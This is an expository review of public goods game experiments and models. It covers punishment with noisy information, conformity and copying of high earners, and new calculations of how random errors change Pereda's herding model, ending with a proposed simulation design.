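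Giving everything usually costs a player 12 tokens, so to outweigh that, punishment must cost free riders at least 12 tokens more than it costs contributors. Each punisher removes 6 tokens. Van Miltenburg and colleagues calculated the expected difference, shown in the table, for groups with different numbers of members willing to punish anyone they see free riding.

| Members willing to punish | Accurate reports, each punishes alone | 20% wrong, each punishes alone | 20% wrong, two must agree | 20% wrong, three must agree |
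| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 18 | 10.8 | 12.5 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 24 | 14.4 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Three willing punishers are more than enough when reports are accurate, but when reports can be wrong, they are enough only if exactly two must agree, and then only by half a token. Requiring agreement protects contributors, because three people rarely make the same mistake about the same person, but it lets free riders escape punishment whenever one of the necessary punishers mistakes them for contributors.

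In the experiment, stricter agreement rules raised cooperation and earnings when reports were accurate, but lowered cooperation when they weren't. With inaccurate reports, groups earned less under every punishment rule than they did when they couldn't punish.

Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, reached a more favourable conclusion about agreement. They had 480 students play 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. Members contributed all or none of their 50 points, with m = 0.3, and contributors again had a 10 percent chance of appearing as free riders. Members either punished on their own, voted on whom to punish, or left the decision to one randomly chosen member.

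| Who decides | Average gift, accurate reports | Average gift, 10% false reports | Earnings, accurate reports | Earnings, 10% false reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each member | 23.3 | 18.8 | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Majority vote | 36.8 | 27.6 | 65.2 | 58.0 |
| One random member | 27.6 | 21.0 | 49.6 | 45.9 |

False reports did the most damage to groups that voted, the only groups where the drop was statistically significant. But these groups did best without errors, and they still earned more with errors than the other groups did. Voting prevented members from taking revenge on people who had punished them, because a majority almost never voted for revenge.

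The two experiments' results probably differ because their errors took different forms. In Ambrus and Greiner's groups, every member saw the same report and real free riders always appeared as free riders, so a majority could easily agree on them. In Van Miltenburg and colleagues' experiment, each player saw something different, which made agreement harder when it was needed. Their players also very rarely punished contributors out of spite, so there was little such punishment for a vote to prevent.

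Van Miltenburg and colleagues also summarise two experiments with errors more like Pereda's. In Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, and a later study by Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, players could give any amount, and each contribution had either a 10 or a 50 percent chance of appearing as a random amount. Players still punished, but punishment raised cooperation and earnings less than it did with accurate information. Grechenig and colleagues found that mistaken punishment made contributors give less, but Fischer and colleagues could not confirm this.

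### Voting for a different punisher

If errors make punishment by fellow members wasteful, groups may prefer to leave punishment to someone else. Markussen and colleagues let groups vote between punishing one another and paying a fixed cost for a central authority, a computer program that fined everyone reported as a free rider. Group membership stayed the same throughout, and members chose to contribute either everything or nothing. In some conditions, 10 percent of the reports sent to group members, the central authority, or both were wrong.

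| Where reports contained errors | Share of groups choosing the central authority |
| --- | --- |
| Nowhere | about 50% |
| Punishment by members only | over 90% |
| Central authority only | about 30% |
| Both | about 70% |

Groups mostly chose whichever system had better information, but when the error rate was the same in both, they moved toward the central authority. Errors lowered average earnings by about 12 percent under the authority and by about 20 percent when members punished each other, because punishment hit the wrong people and some members became reluctant to punish at all.

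The voting pattern remained after Markussen and colleagues controlled for earlier earnings, so earnings didn't fully explain it. They suggest that people accept an unjust fine more easily from an impersonal system than from another group member. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) let players move between systems individually instead of voting. The popularity of central punishment depended on how well players could observe contributions and on whether cooperative members escaped punishment.

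### Punishment with an unpredictable effect

Noise can also affect punishment while everyone sees the contributions correctly. In *The cost of noise*, Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022) had 320 people play online in 80 groups of four, with 10 coins a round and m = 0.5. The groups played 20 rounds for money after two practice rounds. Players could spend up to 10 coins on punishing each of the other members.

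In the control groups, every coin spent on punishment removed exactly 3 coins from its target. In the other groups, the computer drew the number at random for each punishment, from 2 to 4, from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 6. The average was always 3, so a player who cared only about average earnings had no reason to behave differently.

Players earned 10.1 coins a round in the control groups and 5.6 in the groups with the most noise. Each player would have kept 10 coins if nobody had given or punished, so even the control groups gained almost nothing from playing, and the groups with the most noise lost nearly half of those 10 coins.

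Most of the additional loss came from more punishment. Spending on punishment rose from 1.95 to 2.8 coins per player per round, and each coin spent cost the group 4 coins on average. That increase accounts for about 3.4 of the 4.5 coins that players lost, and lower contributions account for roughly one. The share of players who punished someone in a given round rose from 35 to 53 percent.

Players in the control groups spent 0.42 coins a round on punishing members who had given more than they had, while players in the groups with the most noise spent 0.93. Groups with more of this punishment contributed less. After Salahshour and colleagues controlled for this punishment, as well as for the punishment of low contributors and the group's first contributions, the link between noise and contributions was no longer significant. They suggest that players who receive an unexpectedly heavy punishment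 feel unfairly treated and retaliate, but their experiment didn't test this.

The average contribution fell much less than earnings did. Salahshour and colleagues estimate that it dropped by about 0.4 coins for each step up in noise, from roughly 7.7 coins to 6.6. The distribution of contributions changed far more. In the control groups, 62 percent of players gave 8 coins or more, compared with 35 percent with the least noise, 43 percent with a medium amount and 31 percent with the most. The most common average contribution in the control groups was close to the full 10 coins, while many players in the groups with noise settled on 5 or 6.

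Salahshour and colleagues call this hedging and note that it maximises neither the player's income nor the group's. Even the smallest amount of noise almost halved the share of players who gave 8 coins or more, and larger amounts reduced it little further. Adding noise to punishment therefore turned groups with mostly high contributions into groups with many middling ones. Contributions did not collapse, and players did not simply shift toward free riding.

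Punishment may also fail because it often has no effect. Sousa (2010) ran a public goods game in which punishments only sometimes took effect, and found that they couldn't promote cooperation if enforcement was unlikely and free riders seldom lost anything. In Salahshour and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, punishments nearly always did some damage, and players punished more as the damage became harder to predict.

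## Contribution patterns and conformity in experiments

Most public goods experiments show players only the group's average or total contribution. Players who see how many people gave each amount can behave quite differently, even when the average hardly changes.

### Groups of 100 and 1,000

*Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment that Pereda later tried to model. Spanish volunteers played online for 14 days, one round a day, in five groups of about 100 and one of about 1,000. Each player received 10 points a day and could give 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of them. The multiplier r was 10, so m was 0.1 in the smaller groups and 0.01 in the large one. Players didn't know which round would be the last.

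First-round contributions averaged 46.6 percent of the endowment. The average then rose slightly before declining. The rise lasted three rounds in groups that saw only the average and about eight in the others. Averages in the group of 1,000 were indistinguishable from those in the comparable group of 100. The distribution of contributions depended heavily on what players saw.

| Shown after each round | Groups | Typical distribution | Players who always gave 8 or 10 | Players who always gave 0 or 2 |
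| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average, 100 players | 1 | One hump near the middle | 9% | 15% |
| Average, 1,000 players | 1 | One hump near the middle | 9% | 13% |
| Average and distribution, 100 players | 2 | One hump around 6 to 8 points | 18% and 10% | 4% and 14% |
| Distribution only, 100 players | 2 | Split between 0 and 10 by round 6 | 21% and 15% | 7% and 13% |

The split groups and the groups with one hump had similar average contributions, so a researcher who recorded only averages would have missed the difference. The split also affects how earnings are distributed. If half of a group of 100 give 10 points and half give nothing, the fund pays everyone 50, so free riders earn 60 and contributors earn 50. If everyone gives close to 5, everyone earns about 55.

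The split is surprising because players who saw only the distribution could have worked out the average from it. Perhaps a visible average gives people a target in the middle. But members of a group influence one another, so each group is a single observation. The two groups that saw both kinds of information also behaved differently from each other, with one closer to the groups that saw only the average.

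Players in the split groups did not form two fixed camps. Only 28 percent of players in each of these groups always stayed in the top two or the bottom two amounts, compared with 22 to 24 percent in the other groups, so many of the people giving everything or nothing on a given day must have given a different amount on another. Across all six groups, only about 17 percent of players made the same choice in at least 80 percent of rounds. Pereda later counted 5 percent who steadily gave everything and 6 percent who steadily gave nothing, which leaves about 6 percent who stuck to an amount in between.

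Pereda and colleagues suggest that herding could explain the split, but the individual choices offer only weak support. On average, 37 percent of players made choices that correlated with the group's average. This figure probably overstates how many were following the group, because the choices of anyone who gives less as the game goes on will correlate with a falling average. They also tested whether the group's past contributions helped to predict a player's next one, and found no significant link for about 70 percent of players in the smaller groups and 93 percent in the large one. With only 14 rounds, though, the test can easily miss a real influence.

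### Free riding when individual gifts are visible

Pereda knew of no other experiment that had shown players the distribution of contributions, but Carpenter (2004), in *When in Rome*, had done so in much smaller groups. In that experiment, 165 people played ten rounds in groups of five, with 20 tokens each and m = 0.75. The experimenter reshuffled the groups after every round. Some players saw only their group's total, while others also saw what each member had given.

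Contributions started at about half the endowment whether or not individual contributions were visible, but free riding grew faster when they were. Carpenter had predicted this from a model in which people are drawn both to the strategy that earns more and to the most common one. In the model, conformity speeds up free riding only if enough players free ride at the start. If few do, strong conformity can keep everyone contributing.

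Contributions also spread out more when players saw only totals. Their variance roughly doubled, from 27.6 to 56.5, and by round 10 the most common contributions were 20 and 5 tokens. When players saw individual contributions, the variance rose from 27.2 to 42.1 by round 9, then fell to 29.5 in the last round, when the most common contribution was 10 tokens.

Carpenter's players therefore gave more similar amounts when they could see gifts, whereas Pereda and colleagues' groups split when they could see the distribution. The results are easier to reconcile if seeing the average holds people together, because Carpenter's players always saw the total too. But when players saw only an average or total, gifts formed a single peak in Pereda and colleagues' large groups and split in Carpenter's. The two experiments differ in group size, in m and in whether players stayed in the same group, so it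 is unclear which of these differences mattered.

In Carpenter's statistical model, players kept more tokens after meeting more free riders, whether or not they could see individual contributions. This response was at most about a tenth stronger when they could see them.

### Why players may converge without conforming

Suppose four players start by contributing 16, 12, 8 and 4 tokens, and ten rounds later all contribute 2 or less. They may have copied one another, they may be conditional cooperators who cut their contributions because others were giving too little, or each may have learned separately that contributing lowers their earnings. In every case, the average falls and the contributions become more alike.

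Carpenter reshuffled the groups to rule out conditional cooperation, reasoning that nobody would punish strangers for what earlier partners had done. But a player who simply wants to match others can use one group's behaviour to guess what the next will do. Fischbacher and Gächter also reshuffled their groups, and their students still gave more when they expected others to give more. Showing players each other's contributions could also speed up learning, because they can work out that someone who gave nothing earned more.

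A better test is to show players gifts that cannot affect them. Bardsley and Sausgruber did this in *Social Interaction Effects in the Laboratory and Society* with 156 people in Amsterdam, in groups of six with 10 tokens each and m = 0.5. Each person faced 13 situations, only one of which was real and counted for payment. The experimenters had invented the gifts in the other 12. Players knew this but couldn't tell which was real, so they had a reason to take each one seriously.

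In the main situations, a player chose last, after seeing what the other five members had contributed. Half of the participants also saw the contributions of a second group, which had no effect on their own earnings. The table shows what these participants contributed.

| Gifts in own group | Other group gave little | Other group gave a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 2.45 | 2.77 |
| High | 3.97 | 4.83 |

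Players gave more when the second group was generous, although conditional cooperators have no reason to respond to that group. If conformity played no role, a difference this large would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time. Players' own groups had a larger effect, though some of that effect may also have been conformity.

Bardsley and Sausgruber also compared two sets of contributions with the same mean and median. The other members gave 5, 10, 9, 5 and 9 tokens in one set and 10, 0, 9, 10 and 9 in the other. Players responded about equally to both, although the second included a free rider. This suggests that people mostly react to the average, contrary to the split in the large groups, but the comparison covers only one pair of distributions in a game without repetition.

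Katuščák and Miklánek removed the possible motives one at a time in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*. They had 191 students in Prague fill in contribution tables for groups of four, with 10 tokens each and m = 0.75. The slope in the next table is the average number of extra tokens a student gave for each one-token increase in the number they were responding to.

| Number the student responds to | Motives that remain | Slope |
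| --- | --- | --- |
| Average the other members chose to give | All | 0.495 |
| Average of outsiders' choices, which set the members' gifts | Conformity, dislike of unequal earnings, confusion | 0.492 |
| Average of random gifts the computer made for the members | Dislike of unequal earnings, confusion | 0.440 |
| Average of random numbers unrelated to anyone's gifts | Confusion | 0.322 |

The drop between the second and third rows is the effect of conformity. It is about a tenth of the total slope and not clearly different from zero. Returning kindness accounts for almost none of the slope. About two thirds of the slope remains when the number is meaningless, presumably because students misunderstood the game or used the number as a hint. In a second experiment, the share that remained was 45 percent among students who clearly understood the instructions.

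In their published analysis, Bardsley and Sausgruber attributed a third of the response to conformity and two thirds to returning kindness. Katuščák and Miklánek think this underestimates conformity, because players may copy their own group more readily than another group. Their test may also miss some conformity, since students saw only an average and couldn't tell what most people had done.

### Copying high earners

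Players can also copy whoever earns the most, which leads toward free riding. In *Social Learning Strategies and Cooperative Behaviour*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2021) had 286 online participants play six rounds in groups of up to four. Each player had 10 points, and the fund doubled whatever the group gave. In one version of the game, everyone lost their earnings for the round if the group gave fewer than 10 points in total.

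Some players saw everyone's contributions and scores, the group average, a label on the highest earner and stars beside the winner of an earlier quiz. Watson and colleagues compared statistical models in which players moved toward the average (conformity), the highest earner, the quiz winner, or some combination of these. The two best models, which included copying the highest earner but not conformity, received 61 percent of the total support, compared with 10 percent for the four that included conformity.

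The evidence for copying high earners is weaker than those figures suggest. The best model scored only 1.7 points better than one without copying, and the standard error of that difference was 3.3. Only 28 percent of those who answered said they had used the information about others. The experiment measured conformity as movement toward the average, so it doesn't show whether people copy the most common contribution.

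In *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior*, Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues (2016) note that other experiments suggest people ignore their neighbours' earnings. They modelled a prisoner's dilemma with 625 players in which cooperation fell from 60 to about 35 percent. Their simulated players learn from their own payoffs and also care about doing what others do, mainly when they have just cooperated. The model reproduced the average decline and the differences in how often players cooperated by the end. But Realpe-Gómez and colleagues point out that players can often infer others' choices from their own payoffs, so a player who seems to learn from earnings may be responding to those choices.

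Experimenters can test for learning on its own by removing anyone a player could copy. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, participants moved toward the choice that earned them the most even when grouped with computers that played at random. In the Lausanne experiment by Burton-Chellew and Guérin, players' own earnings mattered more than what others gave. Together, these results suggest that much of the convergence toward low contributions comes from people learning the same lesson, and that conformity has a smaller effect.

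### Cuts are larger than increases

Whatever their motive, players don't respond equally to generous and stingy partners. In *A Hybrid Public Good Experiment Eliciting Multi-Dimensional Choice Data* (Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues, 2015), 252 students in Jena played in pairs for 45 rounds, changing partners each time. Each student had 9 tokens, and m was 0.8. They first chose a gift, then said what they would give instead if their partner had given less, the same or more. With a known probability, the computer let one of the two make the change.

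| How students entered the change | First gift | Change if partner gave more | Change if partner gave the same | Change if partner gave less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As a new gift | 4.27 | +0.27 | −0.23 | −1.59 |
| As an amount to add or subtract | 4.04 | +0.50 | −0.21 | −1.52 |

Students mostly kept their gift when their partner had given the same amount. Conformity and conditional cooperation both predict this, along with moves toward the partner's gift, so the experiment can't separate them. But the cuts were three to six times as large as the increases. If a partner's random errors were equally likely to be above or below the student's gift, these responses would lower that gift by an average of 0.5 to 0.7 tokens per error. Di Cagno and colleagues told students only whether the partner had given more or less, so the figures don't show how the response depends on the size of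 an error.

### How trembles show up in a distribution

Uniform trembles spread mistaken choices evenly across all possible gifts. With six possible gifts, a tremble rate of ε removes a share ε of the intended choices and adds ε/6 to the share of players choosing each amount. The next table shows the expected number of players choosing each amount in invented groups of 100. The average gift is 5 points in every row.

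| Group | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split, no trembles | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Split, ε = 10% | 46.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 46.7 |
| One hump, no trembles | 5 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| One hump, ε = 10% | 6.2 | 15.2 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 15.2 | 6.2 |
| Everyone chooses at random | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Random errors are easy to see in the split group because nobody intends to contribute the middle amounts, but they are nearly invisible in the group with a single peak. The conformity measure F falls from 49 to 43 percent in the split group but only from 22 to 21 percent in the single-peaked group.

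If random errors are equally likely to produce each of the six amounts, the error rate can't exceed six times the share of choices that went to the least popular amount. This limit is exactly 10 percent in the split group. In the other group it is 37 percent, which is too high to be useful.

The distribution of mistaken contributions also shows what kind of error players make. Suppose that 100 free riders give something by mistake in 8.3 percent of their choices. If the trembles are uniform, an average of 1.7 players give each of the five positive amounts. If they follow logit choice, about 7.6 give 2 points, 0.6 give 4 and almost nobody gives more. Confused players might cluster around half the endowment.

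The results of the large-group experiment put an upper limit on how often its players trembled. In each of the six groups, between 22 and 28 percent of players never left the top two or the bottom two amounts in 14 rounds. A player who always means to stay within one of these pairs, but trembles with probability ε to an amount drawn uniformly at random, stays within it for all 14 rounds with probability (1 − 2ε/3)^14. At ε = 30 percent, the rate that El-Gamal and Grether estimated in their cage task, at most about 4 percent of players would be expected to stay within a pair. If everyone trembled at the same rate, that rate was at most about 13 to 15 percent.

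The limit would be a few points higher if the software made some of those choices. Players could miss up to two decisions, and the program filled these in by repeating the previous choice 80 percent of the time and changing it by one point otherwise. The limit also doesn't apply if players differ in how careful they are, since a quarter of them could be very careful and the rest careless.

Trembles are easiest to see in steady free riders and full contributors, but choosing players for their steadiness biases the estimate. Players counted as steady if they made the same choice in at least 12 of 14 rounds. If ε were 15 percent, a quarter of the players who always meant to give nothing would fail this test, and the rest would appear to tremble only about 10 percent of the time. A researcher could avoid this bias by identifying steady players from the first seven rounds and counting their departures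 in the last seven. The data are public, so anyone can try this after removing the choices that the software made.

Small groups give much less information. Four players who choose among 21 amounts for ten rounds make 40 choices, and about four of these would be trembles at ε = 10 percent. A researcher would have to pool many such groups to see that trembles are spread evenly across the amounts. The 62 online groups that Arechar and colleagues recruited would produce about 250 trembles, or 12 for each amount. These would be easiest to spot at amounts that few people choose on purpose, such as 13 or 17 tokens.

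## A herding model with random errors added

Pereda's simulated players see how many people gave each amount and try to fit in. They don't calculate their earnings, so neither the multiplier r nor the MPCR affects their decisions. The model is simple enough that short formulas give the effect of adding a trembling hand on the average contribution and on conformity.

### How the players choose

The set-up copies the 2019 experiment, with N players, 14 rounds and gifts of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 points.

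Players begin with a rough idea of how common each amount will be. The model represents this idea with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about several probabilities that must add up to 1. It has a weight α_x for each amount x, and α_0 is the sum of the six weights. A player treats α_x as a number of people already seen giving x, though it need not be a whole number. In the first round, the player gives x with probability α_x/α_0. After that,

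probability of giving x = (c_x + α_x) / (n + α_0),

where c_x is the number of players who gave x and n is the number of decisions the player has seen.

Suppose there are 100 players, every weight is 1/2 (so α_0 is 3), and 40 players gave nothing in the last round. Each player then gives nothing in the next round with probability 40.5/103, or 39 percent. An amount that nobody chose still has a probability of 0.5/103, about half a percent.

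Equivalently, a player copies a randomly chosen member's last gift with probability N/(N + α_0) and otherwise draws an amount from the starting belief. With 100 players and weights of 1/2, 97.1 percent of choices are copies and 2.9 percent are draws from the starting belief, so the model contains something very like a tremble even without added errors.

Archaeologists use almost the same process to study how pottery styles spread. Madsen (2012), in *Neutral Cultural Transmission in Time Averaged Archaeological Assemblages*, describes it as random copying with innovation and distinguishes cases with unlimited possible styles from cases with a fixed number, like the six gifts here. This kind of copying favours no amount over another, so a player is as likely to copy a free rider as a full contributor, and the most common gift attracts players only in proportion to how common it is.

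### Last round or all rounds

In Pereda's equations, players combine the original prior with only the decisions they observed in the previous round. A Bayesian player would normally use every past round, so after ten rounds c_x would include ten rounds of gifts.

The published runs mostly fit the reading that only the last round matters. In one run of 100 players, the average gift fell from 4.6 points to 1.94. If counts accumulated, the average would typically shift by about 0.4 points over the game, and a drop of 2.7 would be almost impossible. If only the last round matters, a typical shift is about one point, so such a drop is unusual but could well occur among 100 runs. One run of 1,000 players is steadier after round five than either reading predicts, so the simulations may differ from the equations in some detail.

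The effect of trembles depends heavily on how many past rounds players remember. Suppose everyone gives 10 in the first round and 5 percent of later choices are uniform trembles. If players remember only the last round, the average contribution falls to about 6.7 by round 14. If they remember every round, it is still about 9.1, because the first few rounds carry so much weight. The calculations below assume that players remember only the last round.

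### Four versions of the model

Pereda ran each of the four versions 100 times with groups of 100 and 100 times with groups of 1,000. In versions A and D, every weight is 1/2, which represents players who know nothing about the game. In B and C, the weights come from the 2019 data (0.1, 0.2, 0.32, 0.2, 0.07 and 0.11, from the smallest gift to the largest). C and D also include players who never change how much they give, in the shares that Pereda counted in the data (5 percent full contributors and 6 percent free riders).

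To compare the runs, Pereda described each one by 84 numbers (the share of players choosing each of the six amounts in each of the 14 rounds) and used an algorithm to group similar runs.

| Version | Starting weights | Fixed players | 100 players | 1,000 players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | All equal | None | Six patterns, the two largest with 32% and 31% of runs | One pattern in 98% of runs |
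| B | From data | None | Gifts around half in 49% of runs, around half but more spread out in 36% | One pattern in 97% of runs, close to the starting weights |
| C | From data | 11% | Polarised in 86% of runs | Mostly middling gifts in 81% of runs |
| D | All equal | 11% | Strongly polarised in 82% of runs | All runs much alike |

Pereda considers version C with 100 players compatible with the experimental groups of that size. In its main pattern, most players give everything or nothing by the end. But with 1,000 players this polarisation mostly doesn't appear, and the other versions also lose their variety. The 2019 experiment can't show whether real people would behave this way, because its group of 1,000 saw only the average.

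For version A, Pereda suggests that members of a large group, unlike those of a small one, have enough information to settle on the same behaviour. The copying rule points to a different explanation. Chance partly determines which players get copied, and in a group of 100 this can make one amount noticeably more popular within a few rounds. In a group of 1,000 the effects of chance mostly average out, so after 14 rounds the gifts are still spread much as they were at the start. The larger group would drift just as far in about ten times as many rounds.

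The difference in version C is harder to explain. Herding players copy fixed players, who never copy anyone, so the herding players gradually move toward giving 0 or 10. With 100 players, the expected share giving one of these amounts rises from 30 percent in the first round to 82 percent in the last. With 1,000 players, of whom 11 percent are fixed, the same calculation gives 84 percent, so the larger group should be polarised too.

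If the larger group had only 11 fixed players in total, the share would reach just 32 percent. That is much closer to Pereda's description, in which some players give everything or nothing, but far fewer than in the smaller group. Perhaps the number of fixed players did not grow with the group in those runs. If so, the failure at 1,000 comes from the simulation's setup and not from the herding rule.

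### Adding the tremble

The results that follow are new calculations from Pereda's rule, not published findings. With uniform trembles at rate ε, the probability of giving x becomes

(1 − ε) × (c_x + α_x)/(N + α_0) + ε/6.

With equal weights, a choice is either a copy of someone's last gift or a uniform random draw. The probability that it is a copy is

s = (1 − ε) × N/(N + α_0).

A copy has the same expected value as last round's average, A, and a random draw has an expected value of 5. The expected average in the next round is therefore

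A′ = s × A + (1 − s) × 5.

Each round multiplies the gap between the average and 5 by s. Suppose 100 players all start by giving 10. Without trembles, s is 0.971, and after 13 updates the average is 5 + 5 × 0.971^13, or 8.4 points. With ε = 5 percent, s is 0.922 and the average is 6.7. If everyone starts by giving nothing, the same trembles raise the average to 3.3. For any starting point and tremble rate, the average moves toward 5 rather than zero.

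Trembles also have lasting effects here. One slip from 10 to 0 lowers the group's total by 10 points in that round and by an expected 9.7 in the next, because others may copy it. Over a 14-round game, a slip in the first round lowers the total by about 116 points if nobody else trembles.

The conformity measure F needs a second formula. Two randomly picked members both copy with probability s². In that case they copy the same person with probability 1/N and so certainly match, and otherwise they copy two different people, who match with probability F. If at least one of the two draws at random, they match with probability 1/6. So

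F′ = s² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × F] + (1 − s²)/6.

Setting F′ equal to F gives the long-run value. *Random copying in space* (2011) uses the reverse measure, the chance that two individuals differ, and finds that it declines exponentially when nobody innovates. The recursion gives the same result when s is 1, because the chance of a difference in a group of 100 falls by 1 percent a round until everyone gives the same amount.

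The table applies both formulas to 100 players with weights of 1/2 who all give 10 in the first round.

| Tremble rate | Average gift, round 14 | F, round 14 | F, long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 8.4 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 8.0 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 5% | 6.7 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 5.9 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 5.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Every choice random | 5.0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Symmetric trembles thus break down conformity and leave average giving at half the endowment. Most of the loss of conformity happens at low tremble rates. In the long run, a rate of 5 percent removes more than 60 percent of the conformity above the chance level, and a rate of 20 percent removes about 90 percent.

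The long-run average of 5 applies across many groups, and a single group's average varies around it. Without trembles, a group's average is typically about 1.3 points away from 5. The distance falls to 0.9 points at ε = 5 percent and 0.5 at 20 percent. Trembles therefore make groups more alike, even though they make the members of each group less alike.

### Why larger groups feel trembles more

The noisy voter model, which physicists use to study opinions, is closely related to this model. In it, people copy one another's opinions and sometimes change their own at random. *Consensus and diversity in multi-state noisy voter models* (Herrerías-Azcué and Galla, 2019) studies a version with more than two opinions. When random changes are rare, the population is usually in full agreement and occasionally switches from one opinion to another, but when they are frequent, several opinions coexist.

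The amount of noise that breaks up agreement is roughly proportional to 1/N. With six options and 100 people, their formulas imply that agreement is usual when random changes are less than about 1 percent as frequent as copying, and that a mixture is usual when they are more than about 5 percent as frequent. Their people change one at a time. Pereda's players all choose at once, which roughly halves both limits. Version A, in which 2.9 percent of choices are draws from the starting belief, is therefore near the halved upper limit even without trembles.

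In a group of 1,000 with equal weights, long-run F is 0.29 without trembles, about the same as in a group of 100. At ε = 5 percent, F is 0.17, almost exactly the chance level, compared with 0.21 in the group of 100.

Data from groups of different sizes could also help distinguish trembles from prior beliefs. For 100 players, a uniform tremble of 5 percent has exactly the same effect as raising every α_x from 0.5 to 1.4, so no amount of data from groups of that size could separate them. In a group of 1,000, the larger weights would account for less than 1 percent of choices, while trembles would still account for 5 percent.

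If the weights stayed at 1/2, 43 percent of all choices in groups of four, the usual size in the laboratory, would come from the starting belief. That is far too many for a model of people who respond to one another, so the weights would have to be much smaller.

### Slips toward zero

The result for the average depends on errors both raising and lowering gifts. If every error produces a gift of zero, the average falls well below 5.

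| Tremble rate, all slips to zero | Average gift, round 14 | Average gift, long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| 5% | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 1.0 |

The long-run average doesn't reach zero because players still occasionally draw from the starting belief. Errors lower the average but raise conformity in this model, because the group largely stops contributing. At ε = 5 percent, about 70 percent of players end up giving nothing, and long-run F is 0.54, nearly double its value without trembles.

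### Players who never change

Fixed players keep the group's spread of gifts stable. The next table shows long-run values for version D with 100 players, assuming that only the 89 herding players make uniform trembles.

| Tremble rate | Players giving 0 or 10 | Average gift | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 87% | 4.6 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 74% | 4.7 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 57% | 4.8 | 0.22 |

Even when one in five herding choices is a random error, more than half of the players give everything or nothing, compared with one third if contributions were spread evenly. The average contribution hardly changes, because the fixed players and the errors are both almost evenly balanced between high and low contributions.

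That balance matters. If the group had six free riders and no full contributors, the long-run average would be only 1.6 points without trembles. Trembles of 5 percent would raise it to 2.7, because players would copy the free riders less often.

*Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model* (2017) shows that, in a voter model with two opinions, pairs of people who hold opposite opinions and never change them affect everyone else like additional noise. The starting weights in Pereda's rule can be read the same way, as if each of the six amounts had half a player who always chose it.

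*Zealots in multi-state noisy voter models* (Khalil and Galla, 2020) extends the analysis to more options. Its formula implies that, with six options and equal numbers of stubborn people supporting each, about a fifth of a stubborn person per option is enough to keep full agreement from being a typical state. Version A has the equivalent of half a stubborn person per option, well above that threshold, so full agreement is rare even when nobody trembles.

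*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes a two-opinion model in which, above a critical number of stubborn people, most of the others side with the larger stubborn camp. In version D, the stubborn free riders outnumber the stubborn full contributors by only six to five. Without trembles, 47 percent of players give nothing and 40 percent give everything.

### Payoffs would change the answer

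The model's most serious gap is that players never respond to earnings, so it can't show free riding spreading because it earns more. It also can't explain why contributions usually fall. With the data-based weights, the expected average contribution stays at about 4.5 points throughout the game, with or without the fixed players. Individual runs rise and fall by chance, and the version C run that Pereda chose to illustrate polarisation rose from 4.7 points to 6.0. Chance alone is unlikely to produce the decline that Pereda and colleagues found in every condition of the experiment.

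Even a small effect of payoffs on copying could lower giving substantially. Suppose players copy someone who gave everything about 10 percent less often than someone who gave nothing, with the other amounts in between. If chance fluctuations are ignored and the 2.9 percent of fresh draws stays the same, the long-run average without trembles drops from 5 points to 2.1. It is 3.7 at ε = 5 percent and 4.6 at 20 percent. Trembles now raise giving because they interrupt the copying that spreads free riding. Chance fluctuations would probably make the drop smaller in a group of 100, but giving should still fall.

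The finding that trembles dissolve conformity is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on players copying each amount only in proportion to its popularity. Suppose instead that an amount with twice as many givers is four times as likely to be copied. If 100 players each start by giving 10 and 5 percent of choices are trembles, the average then settles near 9.6 and F near 0.87, again ignoring chance fluctuations. The errors have little effect because almost nobody copies a few stray gifts.

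Something similar could allow polarisation to persist in large groups. *Herding and idiosyncratic choices* (2018) finds that in the ordinary noisy voter model, the noise level that breaks up agreement falls to zero as the population grows, but that with a nonlinear copying rule, this level does not depend on population size.

### A simulation to settle the rest

The formulas give exact expected values for proportional copying, but they don't cover nonlinear copying, payoffs once chance fluctuations matter, or how often individual groups split. A simulation can cover all three. It should first reproduce the table for uniform trembles, which would catch most coding mistakes, including mixing up last-round and accumulated counts.

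The main runs should use groups of 100 and 1,000, with fixed players making up 11 percent of each. Each setting should run for 14 rounds, to match the experiment, and then for several hundred more to show where the group settles. Suitable tremble rates are 0, 1, 5, 10, 15 and 30 percent, which cover the range that laboratory measurements suggest. The trembles should take three forms: uniform, always zero, and one step up or down from the intended gift.

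Two features of the copying rule need to vary separately from the trembles. The first is how strongly players favour popular amounts, ranging from proportional copying to the squared version above. The second is how much less often they copy people who earned less, ranging from no difference to perhaps 20 percent between a full contributor and a free rider.

For each round, the program should record the average gift, the share of players giving each amount, and F. It should record intended and actual gifts separately so that the direct effect of the slips can be separated from players' reactions to them. Averages in round 14 typically differ by about a point between runs of 100 players, so 1,000 runs per setting would estimate the mean to within about 0.03 points, compared with 0.1 for the 100 runs Pereda used.

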